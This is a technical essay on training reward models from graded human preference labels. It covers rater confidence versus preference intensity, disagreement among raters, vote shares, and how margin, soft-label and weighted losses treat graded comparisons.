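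Shortening the reading time is an easier way to create doubt, but it may also change the stated size of a preference. Kvam, Busemeyer and Pleskac (2021), in *Temporal oscillations in preference strength provide evidence for an open system model*, asked people how strongly they favoured one restaurant gift card over another, 3 to 45 seconds after an initial response. Over that time, the average strength varied by 5.28 points on a 30-point scale when people had not already chosen a card, and by 3.50 points when they had. They conclude that preferences swing back and forth. Six time points seem few to trace such a pattern, although a second experiment with monetary gambles gave similar results.

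Time and choosing first both affected the ratings, so an experiment on AI answers should keep the delay and the order of the questions the same in every condition. Withholding a reference sheet is a cleaner way to make raters less certain than shortening the deadline, because a shorter deadline may also stop them from noticing how serious an error is.

### Comparing grades with a scale built from choices

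Another approach is to build a scale from choices alone and check whether people's numerical ratings fit it. *Scaling preferences using probabilistic choice models* (Kattner and Gast, 2022) did this with 20 abstract paintings. The 145 participants rated each painting from −10 ("totally dislike") to 10 ("totally like"), chose between the paintings in all 190 possible pairs, and then rated each painting again.

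The researchers first checked whether the choices were consistent enough to form a scale. For three paintings where most people prefer A to B and B to C, most should also prefer A to C. Only 2 of 1,140 triples failed this test. The Bradley–Terry model requires a stricter condition, that the majority for A over C be larger than both other majorities. This failed in 206 triples, or 18%. Even so, the choices did not deviate significantly from the model as a whole (p = 0.63). The invented drug answers would fail the stricter condition, since A beats B 99% of the time but beats C only 75%.

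The fitted strengths ranged from 1 for the least popular painting to 16.6 for the most popular. Average ratings rose with the logarithm of strength, which accounted for 89% of the variation in the first ratings and 97% in the second. Kattner and Gast conclude that the ratings cannot be read as direct measures of liking, because equal steps in the rating correspond to equal multiples of liking.

The same result is more encouraging for reward modelling. Reward is the logarithm of Bradley–Terry strength, so the ratings rose roughly linearly with reward. The most popular painting had 16.6 times the strength of the least popular, which is a reward gap of about 2.8. Their first ratings were 6.5 points apart, or about 2.3 points per unit of reward. Choices alone can't show whether people like the most popular painting 16.6 times as much as the least popular.

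A rating of a single painting can't express confidence that it beats another. The close fit therefore suggests that the reward gaps tracked intensity for these paintings, and that the noise was fairly even across pairs. The fit doesn't show what a graded comparison would measure, because participants never said how much they preferred one painting to another. The second ratings may also fit better because people had just compared every painting with all the others.

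The method can fail with more varied material. In a second experiment, 197 people judged 20 faces, and the Bradley–Terry model did not fit (p = 0.003). A more flexible model that treated the gender of the face as a separate feature fit better. So did separate Bradley–Terry models for men's and women's choices (p = 0.70 for each), so combining people with different tastes may have caused some of the misfit. Ratings again rose with the logarithm of the strengths estimated by the more flexible model, and this relationship accounted for 93% to 98% of the variation in ratings.

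To apply this to preference labels, a project would collect choices, grades for each pair and separate ratings of each answer, all for the same set of answers. The important pairs are those like P, where nearly everyone chooses the answer without the spelling mistake, so the reward gap fitted to choices is large, but the separate ratings are almost equal. If grades for these pairs follow the choices, they probably measure confidence. If they follow the difference between the separate ratings, they probably measure intensity. Grades that fall between the two suggest a mixture.

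Wang and colleagues have already made part of this comparison for HelpSteer2, whose raters scored each response for helpfulness before grading the pair. The grades had a correlation of 0.90 with the difference in helpfulness scores, but most of that could come from the two measures agreeing on which response was better. If they always agreed on that but their sizes were unrelated, each being 1, 2 or 3 at random, the correlation would still be 0.86.

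The breakdown by grade is better evidence. Strong preferences came with a helpfulness difference of 3 or 4 in 93.4% of cases, while slight preferences most often came with a difference of 1 (58.0%). This supports the view that HelpSteer2 grades mainly record the size of the preference, as its guidelines intended. But raters gave the helpfulness scores just before the grades and may have tried to be consistent. A rater who can't judge either response may also give both a middling score, which would make the difference small. Collecting the scores and the grades from different people would be a better test.

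Comparing every pair takes a long time when the items are long. The painting study took about 12 minutes per person, including 40 ratings. At HelpSteer3's estimate of four minutes per pair, the 190 comparisons needed to cover every pair of 20 answers would take more than 12 hours, though rereading familiar answers would be faster. Six answers per prompt need only 15 comparisons, but a scale based on so few answers is a weaker test of the model.

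### Training on the grades

A developer may care more about whether the grades improve the reward model than about what they mean. Kaufmann and colleagues designed ResponseRank to test this with any signal that might indicate preference strength, such as a grade, agreement among raters or a short response time.

The method first groups comparisons for which the signal should mean the same thing, such as all comparisons by one rater. Within each group, it ranks the comparisons from the strongest preference to the weakest. It then trains the reward model to produce larger reward gaps for comparisons higher in the ranking. Only the order matters, so "much better" does not need to correspond to a fixed reward gap.

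If the ranked comparisons have reward gaps $s_1, s_2, \ldots, s_k$ in favour of the chosen answers, the model gives the ranking the probability

$$\prod_{j=1}^{k}\frac{e^{s_j}}{1+\sum_{i=j}^{k}e^{s_i}}.$$

The 1 in the denominator comes from an imaginary comparison with a gap of 0, which is always last in the ranking. Ranking this comparison last pushes every real gap above zero, so the model still learns which answer the rater chose. With one comparison in a group, the formula reduces to the Bradley–Terry probability.

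Suppose a rater strongly prefers one answer in the first pair and slightly prefers one in the second. If the model's gaps are 2 and 1, the ranking has a probability of about 0.49 and the loss is 0.72. If the gaps are 1 and 2, the loss rises to 1.53. The ordinary Bradley–Terry loss is 0.44 in both cases, because it doesn't depend on which pair has the larger gap.

Ranking comparisons within groups of similar raters, rather than all together, can greatly affect accuracy. In a simulation with noisy choices, Kaufmann and colleagues generated response times that got shorter as the preference got stronger, then multiplied them by a different random factor in each of five groups to imitate fast and slow raters. The Bradley–Terry model predicted 76.9% of preferences correctly. ResponseRank reached 80.8% when it ranked comparisons within groups, but only 71.0% when it ranked them all together. Pooling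 grades from lenient and strict raters could cause the same problem.

Kaufmann and colleagues then trained reward models on MultiPref, the dataset with four judgements per pair, and repeated each experiment 30 times. They tested the models on RewardBench 2, a separate benchmark for reward models.

- **Agreement** among the four raters raised the score by 3.0 percentage points over the Bradley–Terry model. It also matched that model's final score with about 30% fewer pairs.
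- **Stated grades** ("slight" or "clear"), ranked within each rater, raised it by 0.6 points, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.414).
- **Response times**, also ranked within each rater, performed poorly.

Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that grades helped only a little because a ranking needs comparisons with different grades, and one of the two grades was much more common than the other. They also consider self-reported strength inherently noisy. Raters had to grade each pair, judge several separate qualities and justify their choices, which probably hid any link between response time and preference strength. We can therefore infer little from this result about response times on a simpler form.

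This test needs a random ranking as a control. On held-out MultiPref pairs, models trained with random rankings beat the main Bradley–Terry model, probably because the ranking loss reduced overfitting. A better score on data from the same source therefore doesn't show that the signal contains anything useful. On RewardBench 2, random rankings did not produce this gain.

ResponseRank's success in using rater agreement as a sign of preference strength is weak evidence that agreement measures intensity. Agreement is high for P, the pair with the spelling mistake, and may be low for Q, the pair with different drug doses, so the method would train a larger gap for P. It can still improve scores on a benchmark that counts correct rankings and treats all errors alike, because it gives more weight to reliable labels. The comparison with stated grades is also uneven, because agreement combines four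 people's judgements while each grade is one person's choice between two words.

No published table seems to compare MultiPref's grades with raters' stated confidence. Such a table would show how often raters were certain of a slight preference or unsure of a clear one, and making it would take very little work compared with training a model.

When a form asks raters separately about the size of their preference and their confidence, a fairer training test would rank the same comparisons by stated size, by stated confidence and at random. Developers could then test the model trained on each ranking using answers with errors of known severity, and score it by its share of correct choices and the total harm of its mistakes. If the size answers record intensity, they should help most in reducing total harm. Confidence answers may do more to increase the share of correct choices, since they help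 the model discount labels that are likely to be wrong.

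## Telling one rater's doubt from disagreement among raters

Suppose four raters compare two answers on a scale from −3 (the first is much better) to 3 (the second is much better). They give one pair 3, 3, −3 and −3, and another pair 1, −1, 1 and −1. Both votes are 2–2 and both averages are 0, so anyone who keeps only the vote or the average can't tell the pairs apart. Training a Bradley–Terry model on these votes would push the reward gap toward 0 for each pair.

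The grades of ±3 look like a firm conflict, in which either answer would badly disappoint half of the users. The grades of ±1 may come from four people who see hardly any difference and pick a side more or less at random because the scale has no 0, in which case either answer would do.

A vote share therefore measures neither intensity nor confidence. Raters would vote 4–0 on the spelling mistake (pair P) even though the improvement is tiny, and four raters who are each certain can still split 2–2. With so few raters, the share is also a poor estimate of agreement. If the population is evenly split, four raters will divide 2–2 only 37.5% of the time and will be unanimous 12.5% of the time.

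HelpSteer2's processing would have excluded both pairs from training, the first because its grades are too far apart and the second because its average rounds to 0.

### Asking the same people twice

The size of the grades can suggest whether raters are unsure or disagree, but it can't prove either. Raters comparing the two drug doses (pair Q) may all know that one dose is far better, but guess which one and grade only the size of the difference. They would then produce 3, 3, −3 and −3, just as raters who firmly disagreed would. Asking the same four people again would distinguish guessing from firm disagreement.

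| Situation | First grades | Second grades | Variance within raters | Variance between raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm conflict | 3, 3, −3, −3 | 3, 2, −3, −2 | 0.25 | 10.0 |
| Shared doubt about a large difference | 3, 3, −3, −3 | −3, 3, −3, 3 | 9 | 1.5 |
| Shared indifference | 1, −1, 1, −1 | −1, −1, 1, 1 | 1 | 0.2 |

The variance of two grades from one rater is half their squared difference. In the middle row, two raters each change their grade by 6 points, which gives each a variance of 18. The other two give the same grade twice, so their variance is 0. The average within-rater variance is 9.

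The four raters' own averages in that row are 0, 3, −3 and 0, and these have a variance of 6. Some of that is chance, since an average of two unsteady grades is itself unsteady. With $m$ grades per rater, the correction is

$$\text{between} = \text{variance of the raters' averages} - \frac{\text{within}}{m}.$$

Here the estimate is $6 - 9/2 = 1.5$. An estimate from four people is very rough, and 1.5 could easily arise even if they had no lasting differences. In practice, a project would average both figures over many pairs.

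Plain choices allow a similar split. Suppose a rater picks answer A with probability $p$ each time they see the pair. They contradict themselves with probability $2p(1-p)$. Two different raters contradict each other with probability $2\bar p(1-\bar p)$, where $\bar p$ is the average of $p$ over raters, and the second probability exceeds the first by exactly twice the variance of $p$. So

$$\text{share of variance within raters} = \frac{\text{rate at which raters contradict themselves}}{\text{rate at which raters contradict each other}}.$$

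If raters contradict each other on 28% of comparisons and themselves on 14%, half of the variance is within raters.

Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, come close to measuring both how often raters agree with themselves and how often they agree with each other. They had 33 people on a graduate course judge 720 pairs of answers, with two people on each pair. Everyone judged their pairs in two formats at different times, once by scoring each answer from 1 to 5 and once by choosing between the two. A rater's preference was the same in both formats 60% of the time. Two raters who both used the choice format agreed 59% of the time.

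Taken at face value, people disagreed with themselves almost as often as with each other, and nearly all the variance was within raters. But the change of format must account for some of the self-contradiction, so this is better read as an upper limit. (Measured by kappa, the difference is wider, 0.50 against 0.40.)

The pairs that raters disagreed on also changed with the format. The correlation between a pair's disagreement in the two formats was only 0.2, and Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that very few pairs are ambiguous in every format. This conclusion is probably too strong, because two raters give a very noisy measure of how contested a pair is, so the correlation would be low even if the same pairs were hard in both formats.

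In other tasks, disagreement seems to reflect lasting differences between people. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) had raters judge how similar two responses were, then showed them some pairs again after a long delay with the order reversed. Individual raters were very consistent, yet agreement among them on overall similarity was only 0.373 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. In *Understanding and Predicting Human Label Variation in Natural Language Inference through Explanation* (2023), raters judged whether one sentence follows from another and could mark several labels if they were torn. They marked just one in 83% of cases, so much of the variation came from raters who each gave a clear answer but disagreed with one another. Neither task asked for preferences, but both show that low agreement need not mean that anyone is in doubt.

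The split can also count doubt as disagreement, because raters who are unsure may still repeat their choices. If half of them always pick the more professional-sounding answer and the other half always pick the shorter one, the calculation attributes all the variance to differences between raters. Raters who remember their first answer will cause the same error on a smaller scale. Variance between raters is therefore an upper limit on real disagreement, so the project still has to ask raters how sure they are.

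### Agreement before and after discussion

OpenAI's work on summaries has some of the earliest agreement figures for reward modelling. Stiennon and colleagues report that their hired raters agreed with each other on 72% of comparisons in the training data. On one type of comparison, which the researchers had judged most often themselves, raters agreed with researchers 77% of the time and researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. (These figures leave out cases in which someone was indifferent.)

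Agreement among the researchers depended heavily on the pair of summaries. It was about 65% when both came from the same trained model and about 80% when one came from a weaker model and the other from a person. It was about 95% in cases the researchers had discussed.

The last figure suggests that much of the original disagreement was not a lasting difference in taste. One person may have missed a sentence in the Reddit post, or the two may have understood "a good summary" differently, and a conversation can fix both. But they may not have felt unsure beforehand, since people can be quite certain until someone points out what they overlooked.

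Colleagues may also reach agreement because they defer to each other, or because they settle on a convention just to close the question. These colleagues had written the raters' instructions together, so they started with more in common than most people would. A stricter test would have each person judge the pair again in private after the discussion, and then judge new pairs of the same kind.

Stiennon and colleagues also found that the majority choice of three raters matched the researchers 77% of the time, up from 72% for a single rater. Independent errors cancelling out could explain a gain of about this size. If everyone independently picks the better summary with probability 0.83, two people agree 72% of the time, and a majority of three agrees with a fourth person 78% of the time.

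However, the same numbers would result if nobody made a mistake and 83% of people simply preferred one summary while 17% preferred the other. A majority of three would still predict the next person's choice better than a single rater's choice would. The improvement from voting is therefore not evidence that the minority was wrong.

Gooding and Mansoor (2023), in *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reproduce two votes from this dataset. In one, 22 raters split 11–11 between two summaries of a post about whether to revisit childhood places on a road trip. In the other, on a post about dating a married man, the vote was 22–0 for the summary that mentions he is separated from his wife.

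They argue that agreement largely reflects how much the two summaries differ in quality. That fits the unanimous vote, since the losing summary is misleading as well as clumsy. The 11–11 vote could mean that the road-trip summaries are about equally good. But one of them also asks for the best route, while the other asks only about places, so half of the raters may have wanted the extra question and half may have disliked it. The share of raters who prefer a given summary could still be anywhere from roughly 30% to 70%. Another 22 raters would narrow that range but wouldn't show which explanation is right.

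### Pairs on which firm preferences diverge

*Diverging Preferences* uses grades to separate conflict from indifference. It draws on the individual judgements behind MultiPref and HelpSteer2, including HelpSteer2 pairs that the public release omitted because of high disagreement. It counts a pair as diverging if raters disagreed about which response was better, unless every judgement was a tie or a slight preference. By this rule, the invented ±3 pair would count as diverging but the ±1 pair would not.

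For HelpSteer2, each rater's preference was graded by the difference between their helpfulness scores for the two responses. A difference of 1 point counted as a slight preference, and a difference of 2 or more as a significant one. By this definition, 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs and 39% of MultiPref pairs diverged. In 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs and 11% of all MultiPref pairs, each response had at least one rater who significantly preferred it.

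The researchers then read samples of the diverging pairs and sorted the likely causes into ten categories. A pair could have several.

| Possible cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Request open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |
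| One refusal against another | 20% | 0% |
| Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |

The other two categories, refusals over a model's abilities and cases where one response refuses and the other complies, each covered about 5% or less. In one MultiPref example, someone asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. One response is 356 words long and the other is 53, so people would understandably differ.

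*Diverging Preferences* concludes that most disagreement comes from individual tastes and not from mistakes. The sample supports a weaker claim, that most of these pairs contain something people could reasonably disagree about. The researchers inferred the causes from the responses without asking the raters, and each rater had judged each pair only once. Many pairs differ in length, including those where a rater was torn for some other reason. The grades don't establish the cause either, because a rater who grades only the size of a preference can call an answer "significantly better" while guessing.

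Errors are the category closest to pair Q. Some raters may miss an error that is hard to spot, or raters may notice the same error and disagree about how much it matters. Checking the facts should settle the first kind of disagreement but not the second.

Standard reward models hardly reflected any of this. On new HelpSteer2 pairs, a model trained to predict the raters' combined scores gave an average reward gap of 1.57 when raters agreed, 1.22 on diverging pairs, and 1.34 on those with significant preferences on both sides. It therefore treated the sharper conflicts slightly more like agreement. The average gap was 0.86 for pairs that most raters called a tie.

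The researchers also tested whether a small gap could at least serve as a warning of conflict. They scored each model by how often it would rank a contested pair as more contested than an agreed one, where 0.5 is chance. Every standard model fell between 0.40 and 0.49. (Models that predict a spread of rewards for each response did better, at up to 0.65.)

One plausible reason is that a reward model scores new pairs using features it saw in training. If longer answers usually win in the training data, the model will score a long answer about necklaces much higher than a short one, whether or not people are split on that question. AI models used as judges behave similarly. With one widely used judging prompt, the judge picked a winner in 73.8% of MultiPref pairs where raters diverged and 73.1% of pairs with high agreement.

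### Learning from vote shares

Some researchers train reward models on how all the raters voted instead of only the majority choice. This keeps more information, but they still have to assume what a split vote means.

In *Beyond the Binary*, Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024) note that a vote can split because the prompt has several good answers or because the two responses are near paraphrases. Their method treats both cases alike. It turns a vote into a margin between 0 and 1 by dividing its distance from an even split by the largest possible distance. A 10–0 vote gives 1, a 7–3 vote gives 0.4 and a 5–5 vote gives 0. They describe this margin as the strength of the group's preference, but pair P would get the full margin because of a spelling mistake.

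The ten votes for each pair came from asking Llama 3 70B the same question ten times, with random variation in its answers, because ten human votes per pair would have cost too much. The votes stand in for ten people, but they measure one model's inconsistency. If two groups of people firmly disagreed and the model always gave one group's answer, the votes would not show the disagreement.

The margin may still have helped a little. The test compared rewards with forecasts from three people, who estimated how many people out of ten would prefer each answer. On the 106 prompts with several good answers, the correlation rose from 0.57 to 0.63, but a rise that small could be chance. On the 44 prompts with one correct answer, it stayed at 0.80.

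In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) treat a split vote as disagreement among raters. They train several reward models and weight them so that the total weight of the models that score an answer higher matches the share of raters who prefer it. If 70% of raters prefer A, then models with 70% of the weight should give A the higher reward. They add the models one at a time, training each new one on the errors the earlier ones left.

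Under the usual Bradley–Terry interpretation, a 50% vote means that both answers have the same shared reward and the choices are noise. Halpern and colleagues instead assume that every rater has a definite preference on every pair, so a 50% vote means that half the people want A and half want B. Their method would train opposing models on the ±1 pair as readily as on the ±3 pair.

Vote shares alone can't identify groups of raters, because infinitely many mixtures of raters fit the same shares. Suppose raters split 50/50 over two answers about a poem and again over two answers about tax. The same half could have preferred the shorter answer both times, or the two halves could overlap only by chance. If we don't assume that each rater has a definite preference, every rater may also have been guessing on both questions.

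On MultiPref, HelpSteer2 and two other datasets, two to four models together often matched the votes more closely than any single model that has to pick a side. That benchmark is easy to beat, because a model that must pick a side has a squared error of 0.25 on every evenly split pair, while a single Bradley–Terry model that predicted 50% would have none. The result shows that a small set of firm viewpoints can reproduce the votes, but not that the raters held those viewpoints.

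*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) uses vote shares from MultiPref and both HelpSteer datasets as soft labels to learn a spread as well as a reward. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) reports that different people's ratings of the same answer often form separate clusters instead of scattering around one value. Disagreement among raters should produce such clusters, but raters who are guessing could also produce them, for example with grades of 3, 3, −3 and −3.

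### Answers without a settled preference

Both readings of a split vote assume that each rater has some preference to report. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that this is often false, especially for questions about values. In PRISM, a public dataset in which people score chatbot answers, they found 44 cases where the same person gave identical exchanges scores at least 15 points apart. One rater gave scores of 10, 50 and 100 to an exchange consisting of "Hello" and a polite reply. Another gave scores of 89 and then 15 to an accurate explanation of the rules for burying a geocache.

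The researchers classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, meaning answers with no real preference behind them. Another 14 were preferences that raters had constructed on the spot. For example, one rater scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and later at 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. The researchers picked these cases for their inconsistency, so the cases show that such answers exist but not how common they are. The classification also depends on the researchers' judgment of which exchanges could support a preference.

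In PluriHarms, 100 people scored how harmful prompts were, from 0 to 100. Removing the less consistent raters changed the majority's verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. The more consistent half also gave scores 13.2 points higher on average. If inconsistency were only random error, removing the less consistent raters should not shift the average so far in one direction.

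However, for this result, Ghafouri and colleagues measured raters' consistency without using repeated questions. They grouped prompts by theme, such as self-harm or privacy, and compared how much a rater's scores varied within a theme with how much they varied across random sets of prompts. A careful rater should score a request for ways to prevent self-injury very differently from a request for ways to commit it. That rater would look inconsistent, while someone who gave every self-harm prompt a 90 would look reliable. The filter may therefore have removed some of the people who read the prompts most closely.

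Two groups with different standards would also produce these changed verdicts. In simulations with panels of five, 17 verdicts differed from those of the full pool when all five raters came from the more consistent half, and 11 differed when all five came from the other half. We can't determine from these counts which half was right.

Inconsistency may also reflect honest doubt about hard cases. *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022) lists difficult cases, subjectivity and several plausible answers among the reasons why labels vary, and argues against discarding that variation. A rater who has a 75% chance of choosing A each time, independently of earlier choices, will give the same answer twice only 62.5% of the time. Their labels still carry information, and removing such raters would increase the share of raters who are sure of everything.

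Ghafouri and colleagues agree that choosing A in 75% of contexts can be a weak but real preference, and that training on it can be defensible. But they object to treating every inconsistency that way, because some raters have no preference and others react to wording that a model should ignore. Their own analysis gives some support to reading inconsistency as honest doubt. Inconsistency varied more between themes (variance 0.036) than between raters (0.008), and traits such as age, education and politics predicted almost none of it. So some themes made most raters less consistent, which honest doubt would do, but so would mixing mild and severe prompts within a theme.

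"Hello" isn't a hard case, so doubt is a poor explanation for its scores. For the other cases, it would help to ask raters for their confidence on both occasions. A rater who picks A with 60% confidence and a week later picks B with 55% is unsure and has reported it accurately. A rater who picks A and then B, both with 95% confidence, was not reporting doubt, and the reversal is more likely due to inattention, a change of standard or the lack of any settled preference.

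Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5–8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items before each repeat and at least 15 to 20 repeats per rater. Twenty repeats are enough to identify someone who answers at random, but the standard error of a rater's repeat rate is still about 10 percentage points. It makes sense to take the repeats from pairs that several raters share. Stiennon and colleagues drew 10–20% of each rater's questions from a common pool, and showing some of those twice would have given them both rates needed to split the variance.

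## Choosing a training loss for graded labels

Even when developers know what the grades record, they still have to choose how the grades should change the reward model. They have tried at least four kinds of loss, which can have opposite effects on the model for the same label. Suppose a rater marks answer A as "better" than answer B, on a scale of "slightly better", "better" and "much better", and the reward model already gives A a reward 2 units higher than B.

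The ordinary Bradley–Terry loss ignores the grade. If $g$ is the reward gap in favour of the chosen answer, the slope of the loss with respect to $g$ has size $1-\sigma(g)$, which determines how strongly a training step widens the gap. This size is 0.50 when the gap is 0 and 0.12 when the gap is 2. It keeps shrinking as the gap grows but never reaches zero.

### A grade as a required gap

The margin loss in *Llama 2* subtracts an amount $m$ that grows with the grade:

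$$L=-\log\sigma(g-m).$$

Meta's developers tried two sets of margins. The larger set was 3 for "significantly better", 2 for "better", 1 for "slightly better" and 0 for the lowest grade, and the smaller set was a third of that. With a margin of 2, the push at a gap of 2 is 0.50, compared with 0.12 without a margin, because the gap only just meets the margin. The push falls to 0.12 when the gap reaches 4.

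A grade therefore means "at least this much better", with no upper limit. This is a problem for pair P, where one answer has a spelling mistake. Nearly everyone picks the clean answer and calls it slightly better, so the margin is small, but the loss keeps falling as the reward gap grows beyond it. A margin can widen the gap for large differences but can't limit it for small, obvious ones.

Margins also widen reward gaps when raters disagree. In the first section's example, 73 of 100 labels favoured A and the best gap was about 1. Giving all 100 labels a margin of 2 raises the best gap to about 2.56, with no change in the votes. For an evenly split pair, the best gap stays at 0. Meta's developers saw a similar effect across their test set, where margins pushed rewards towards two extremes and larger margins had a stronger effect. They warned that reinforcement learning can be sensitive to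 such shifts.

The effect of the margin also depends on how often raters use each grade. As Llama 2 improved, its raters chose "negligibly better / unsure" much more often. That grade has a margin of 0, so the ordinary loss applied to a growing share of the data. This may partly explain why Meta found the margin less useful by the time of Llama 3.

*Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) objects that margins like these do not follow from any model of how people assign grades. One interpretation that comes close treats a rater's impression as the reward gap $g$ plus logistic noise, so that $\sigma(g-m)$ is the probability that the impression exceeds $m$. The margin loss would then suit a label that revealed only that the impression had passed some cutpoint. But a rater who chooses "better" also indicates that the impression fell short of "much better", and the margin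 loss discards that information.

### A grade as a probability

A soft label replaces the certain win with a probability $p$:

$$L=-p\log\sigma(g)-(1-p)\log\sigma(-g).$$

Afsharrad and colleagues illustrate this loss with targets of 0.65, 0.75, 0.85 and 0.95 for four grades. Using the top three for the three grades here, "better" gets 0.85. The loss is lowest when the model's predicted probability equals the target, which happens at

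$$g=\log\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

For a label of 0.85, the loss is lowest at a reward gap of 1.73. At a gap of 2, the model gives A an 88% chance of being preferred, so training narrows the gap slightly, with a gradient of 0.03.

Each target probability a developer picks implies a reward gap. Targets of 0.75, 0.85 and 0.95 imply gaps of 1.10, 1.73 and 2.94, so moving from 0.85 to 0.95 widens the gap almost twice as much as moving from 0.75 to 0.85. The gap grows quickly as the target approaches 1, and a target of 0.99 implies a gap of 4.60.

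Using a rater's confidence as a soft label turns doubt into a smaller reward difference. On the form with two questions, the rater was 99% sure about pair P and 70% sure about pair Q, the drug doses. Training on these labels gives a reward gap of 4.60 for P and 0.85 for Q, so correcting the typo in P earns over five times as much reward as avoiding the wrong dose in Q. These gaps would suit a model that only has to predict whether the rater picked the better answer, but the next stage of RLHF uses them as measures of how much better one answer is than the other.

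*Margin Matching Preference Optimization* (Kim, Seo and colleagues, 2024) uses the same loss but starts from intensity. It converts a difference in quality $d$ into a target $p=\sigma(\gamma d)$, where $\gamma$ is a scale. The loss is lowest when $\sigma(g)=p$, so the best gap $g$ is $\gamma d$. In the paper's illustration, quality differences of 9 and 3 points become targets of 0.95 and about 0.7. A scale of 0.33 roughly reproduces those targets and implies gaps of about 3.0 and 1.0, which preserves the three-to-one ratio.

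The probability here only serves to give the model a finite target gap. A target probability of 1 requires an infinite gap, which encourages overfitting. Whether the resulting gap reflects intensity depends on the scores. Kim and colleagues used GPT-4's ratings of single answers for one dataset and net votes on Reddit for another. Net votes depend on how many people saw an answer and liked it, so they can be large even if each voter found the answer only slightly better.

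They also chose $\gamma$ by validation accuracy, which depends only on which answer gets the higher reward. It therefore can't show that a reward gap of 1 represents the right difference in quality.

If raters give numbers, developers can skip the probabilities and train the reward gap $g$ to match the stated difference $d$ by minimising $(g-d)^2$. Wang and colleagues did something similar with single answers in HelpSteer2, training a model to predict helpfulness scores from 0 to 4. Its predictions mostly stayed in that range, so a 3 still meant "mostly helpful". Their best Bradley–Terry model gave rewards from −33.5 to about 2.7 on a benchmark, which have no meaning on their own. For graded pairs, the developer would first have to assign a number to each grade, deciding for example whether "much better" is three or thirty times "slightly better".

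### When a soft label is unbiased

Liu and colleagues give a condition under which grades can serve as probabilities. A clear win for A counts as 1, a clear win for B as 0, and the other grades as numbers in between. For every pair, the average over raters must equal the share of the population that prefers A. Binary choices between A and B satisfy this condition if the raters are a random sample. With ties counted as 0.5, a pair on which 80% of the population prefers A would satisfy it if 60% of raters chose A and 40% chose the tie, since $0.6+0.4\times0.5=0.8$.

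Under this condition, the soft-label loss is the same on average as the loss on plain choices, so with unlimited data both would lead to the same reward model. With limited data, grades have an advantage because they are less random than plain choices. Liu and colleagues prove that finer grades never raise the model's Rademacher complexity, a measure of how easily it can fit pure noise.

Their experiments don't test whether people meet the condition. They took probabilities from a large reward model and randomly rounded them to the available grades, keeping the average correct. Five-level labels then worked better than plain choices, as the theory predicts.

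Real raters could easily break the condition, depending on what they think they are grading.

| What raters grade | Example | Average label | Share preferring A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the preference | Everyone marks the clean answer in P "slightly better", coded as 0.75 | 0.75 | Nearly 1.00 |
| Confidence | 70% choose A and 30% choose B, and all are 70% sure | 0.58 | 0.70 |
| Expected agreement | Everyone predicts that 70% will prefer A | 0.70 | 0.70 |

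If A is the better answer, the raters in the middle row are honest and perfectly calibrated, because 70% of the labels they mark 70% are right. Yet their average label is $0.7\times0.7+0.3\times0.3=0.58$, because their doubt is counted twice, once in the split between raters and again in each soft label. This lowers the best gap from 0.85 to 0.32.

Of these three, only forecasts of agreement meet the condition, which is why Liu and colleagues want "slightly better" to mean that 75% of the population would agree. Under this instruction, a rater who prefers B but expects most people to prefer A should mark A as better. Some raters will probably refuse or forget to do this.

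A project can check the condition directly by collecting plain choices from a separate group of raters on a few hundred of the same pairs, then grouping the pairs by average grade. If the preferred responses in pairs with an average label near 0.75 win about 75% of the separate votes, soft labels are reasonable. If they win 95%, the grades probably measure the size of the preference, or the raters who gave them were too cautious.

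### A grade as a number of votes

For HelpSteer2, Wang and colleagues multiplied the ordinary loss by the grade:

$$L=-w\log\sigma(g),\qquad w=1,\ 2\text{ or }3.$$

Weighting the loss by the grade is like showing the model the strongly graded pairs more often. A "better" label counts twice, so at a reward gap of 2 the size of the gradient doubles from 0.12 to 0.24. Like the margin loss, this loss keeps widening the gap indefinitely when a pair has only one label.

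If a pair has several labels, the best gap is the logarithm of the ratio of A's total weight to B's. Suppose two raters call A "slightly better" and one calls B "much better". The gap is $\log(2/1)=+0.69$ in A's favour without weights, but it becomes $\log(2/3)=-0.41$, in B's favour, if "much better" has three times the weight of "slightly better".

The reversal may be right if grades measure preference intensity and raters use them alike, because B's one supporter would lose more than A's two supporters would gain. It may also be right if grades measure confidence. Let "slightly better" mean 60% sure and "much better" 90% sure, and let the raters' errors be independent. The odds in favour of B are then

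$$\frac{0.9/0.1}{(0.6/0.4)^2}=4,$$

so B is the better answer with a probability of 80%. The weighted loss gives B only 60%. When the aim is to pick the likelier answer, votes should count in proportion to their log-odds, which are 0.41 and 2.20, a ratio of more than five to one. Weights of 1 and 3 are a guess under either interpretation.

Weights have no effect on the best gap when every label for a pair has the same grade. If 73 of 100 raters choose A and all 100 grade their choice as "better", the weights cancel and the gap is still 1. The weighted loss gives pairs with larger differences more influence over what the model learns from the whole dataset, but it does not directly make their gaps larger. P would have little influence, but nothing would limit its gap.

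Wang and colleagues prefer weights to margins partly because of how the two losses treat pairs the model already ranks correctly. With a reward gap of 1 on a pair graded "much better", the margin loss is 2.13 and the weighted loss is 0.94. They suggest that the high margin loss could lead the model away from its correct prediction. But the update depends on the gradient of the loss rather than its value. The gradients with respect to the gap are similar in size (0.88 for the margin loss and 0.81 for the weighted loss), and both widen the gap in the right direction.

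The losses differ more at the extremes. If the model ranks the same pair badly wrong, with a gap of −3, the push is 1.00 with a margin and 2.86 with a weight. If it ranks the pair correctly, with a gap of 3, the push is 0.50 with a margin and 0.14 with a weight. The weighted loss therefore acts mostly on pairs in the wrong order, while the margin loss keeps widening the gap in pairs that are already in the right order.

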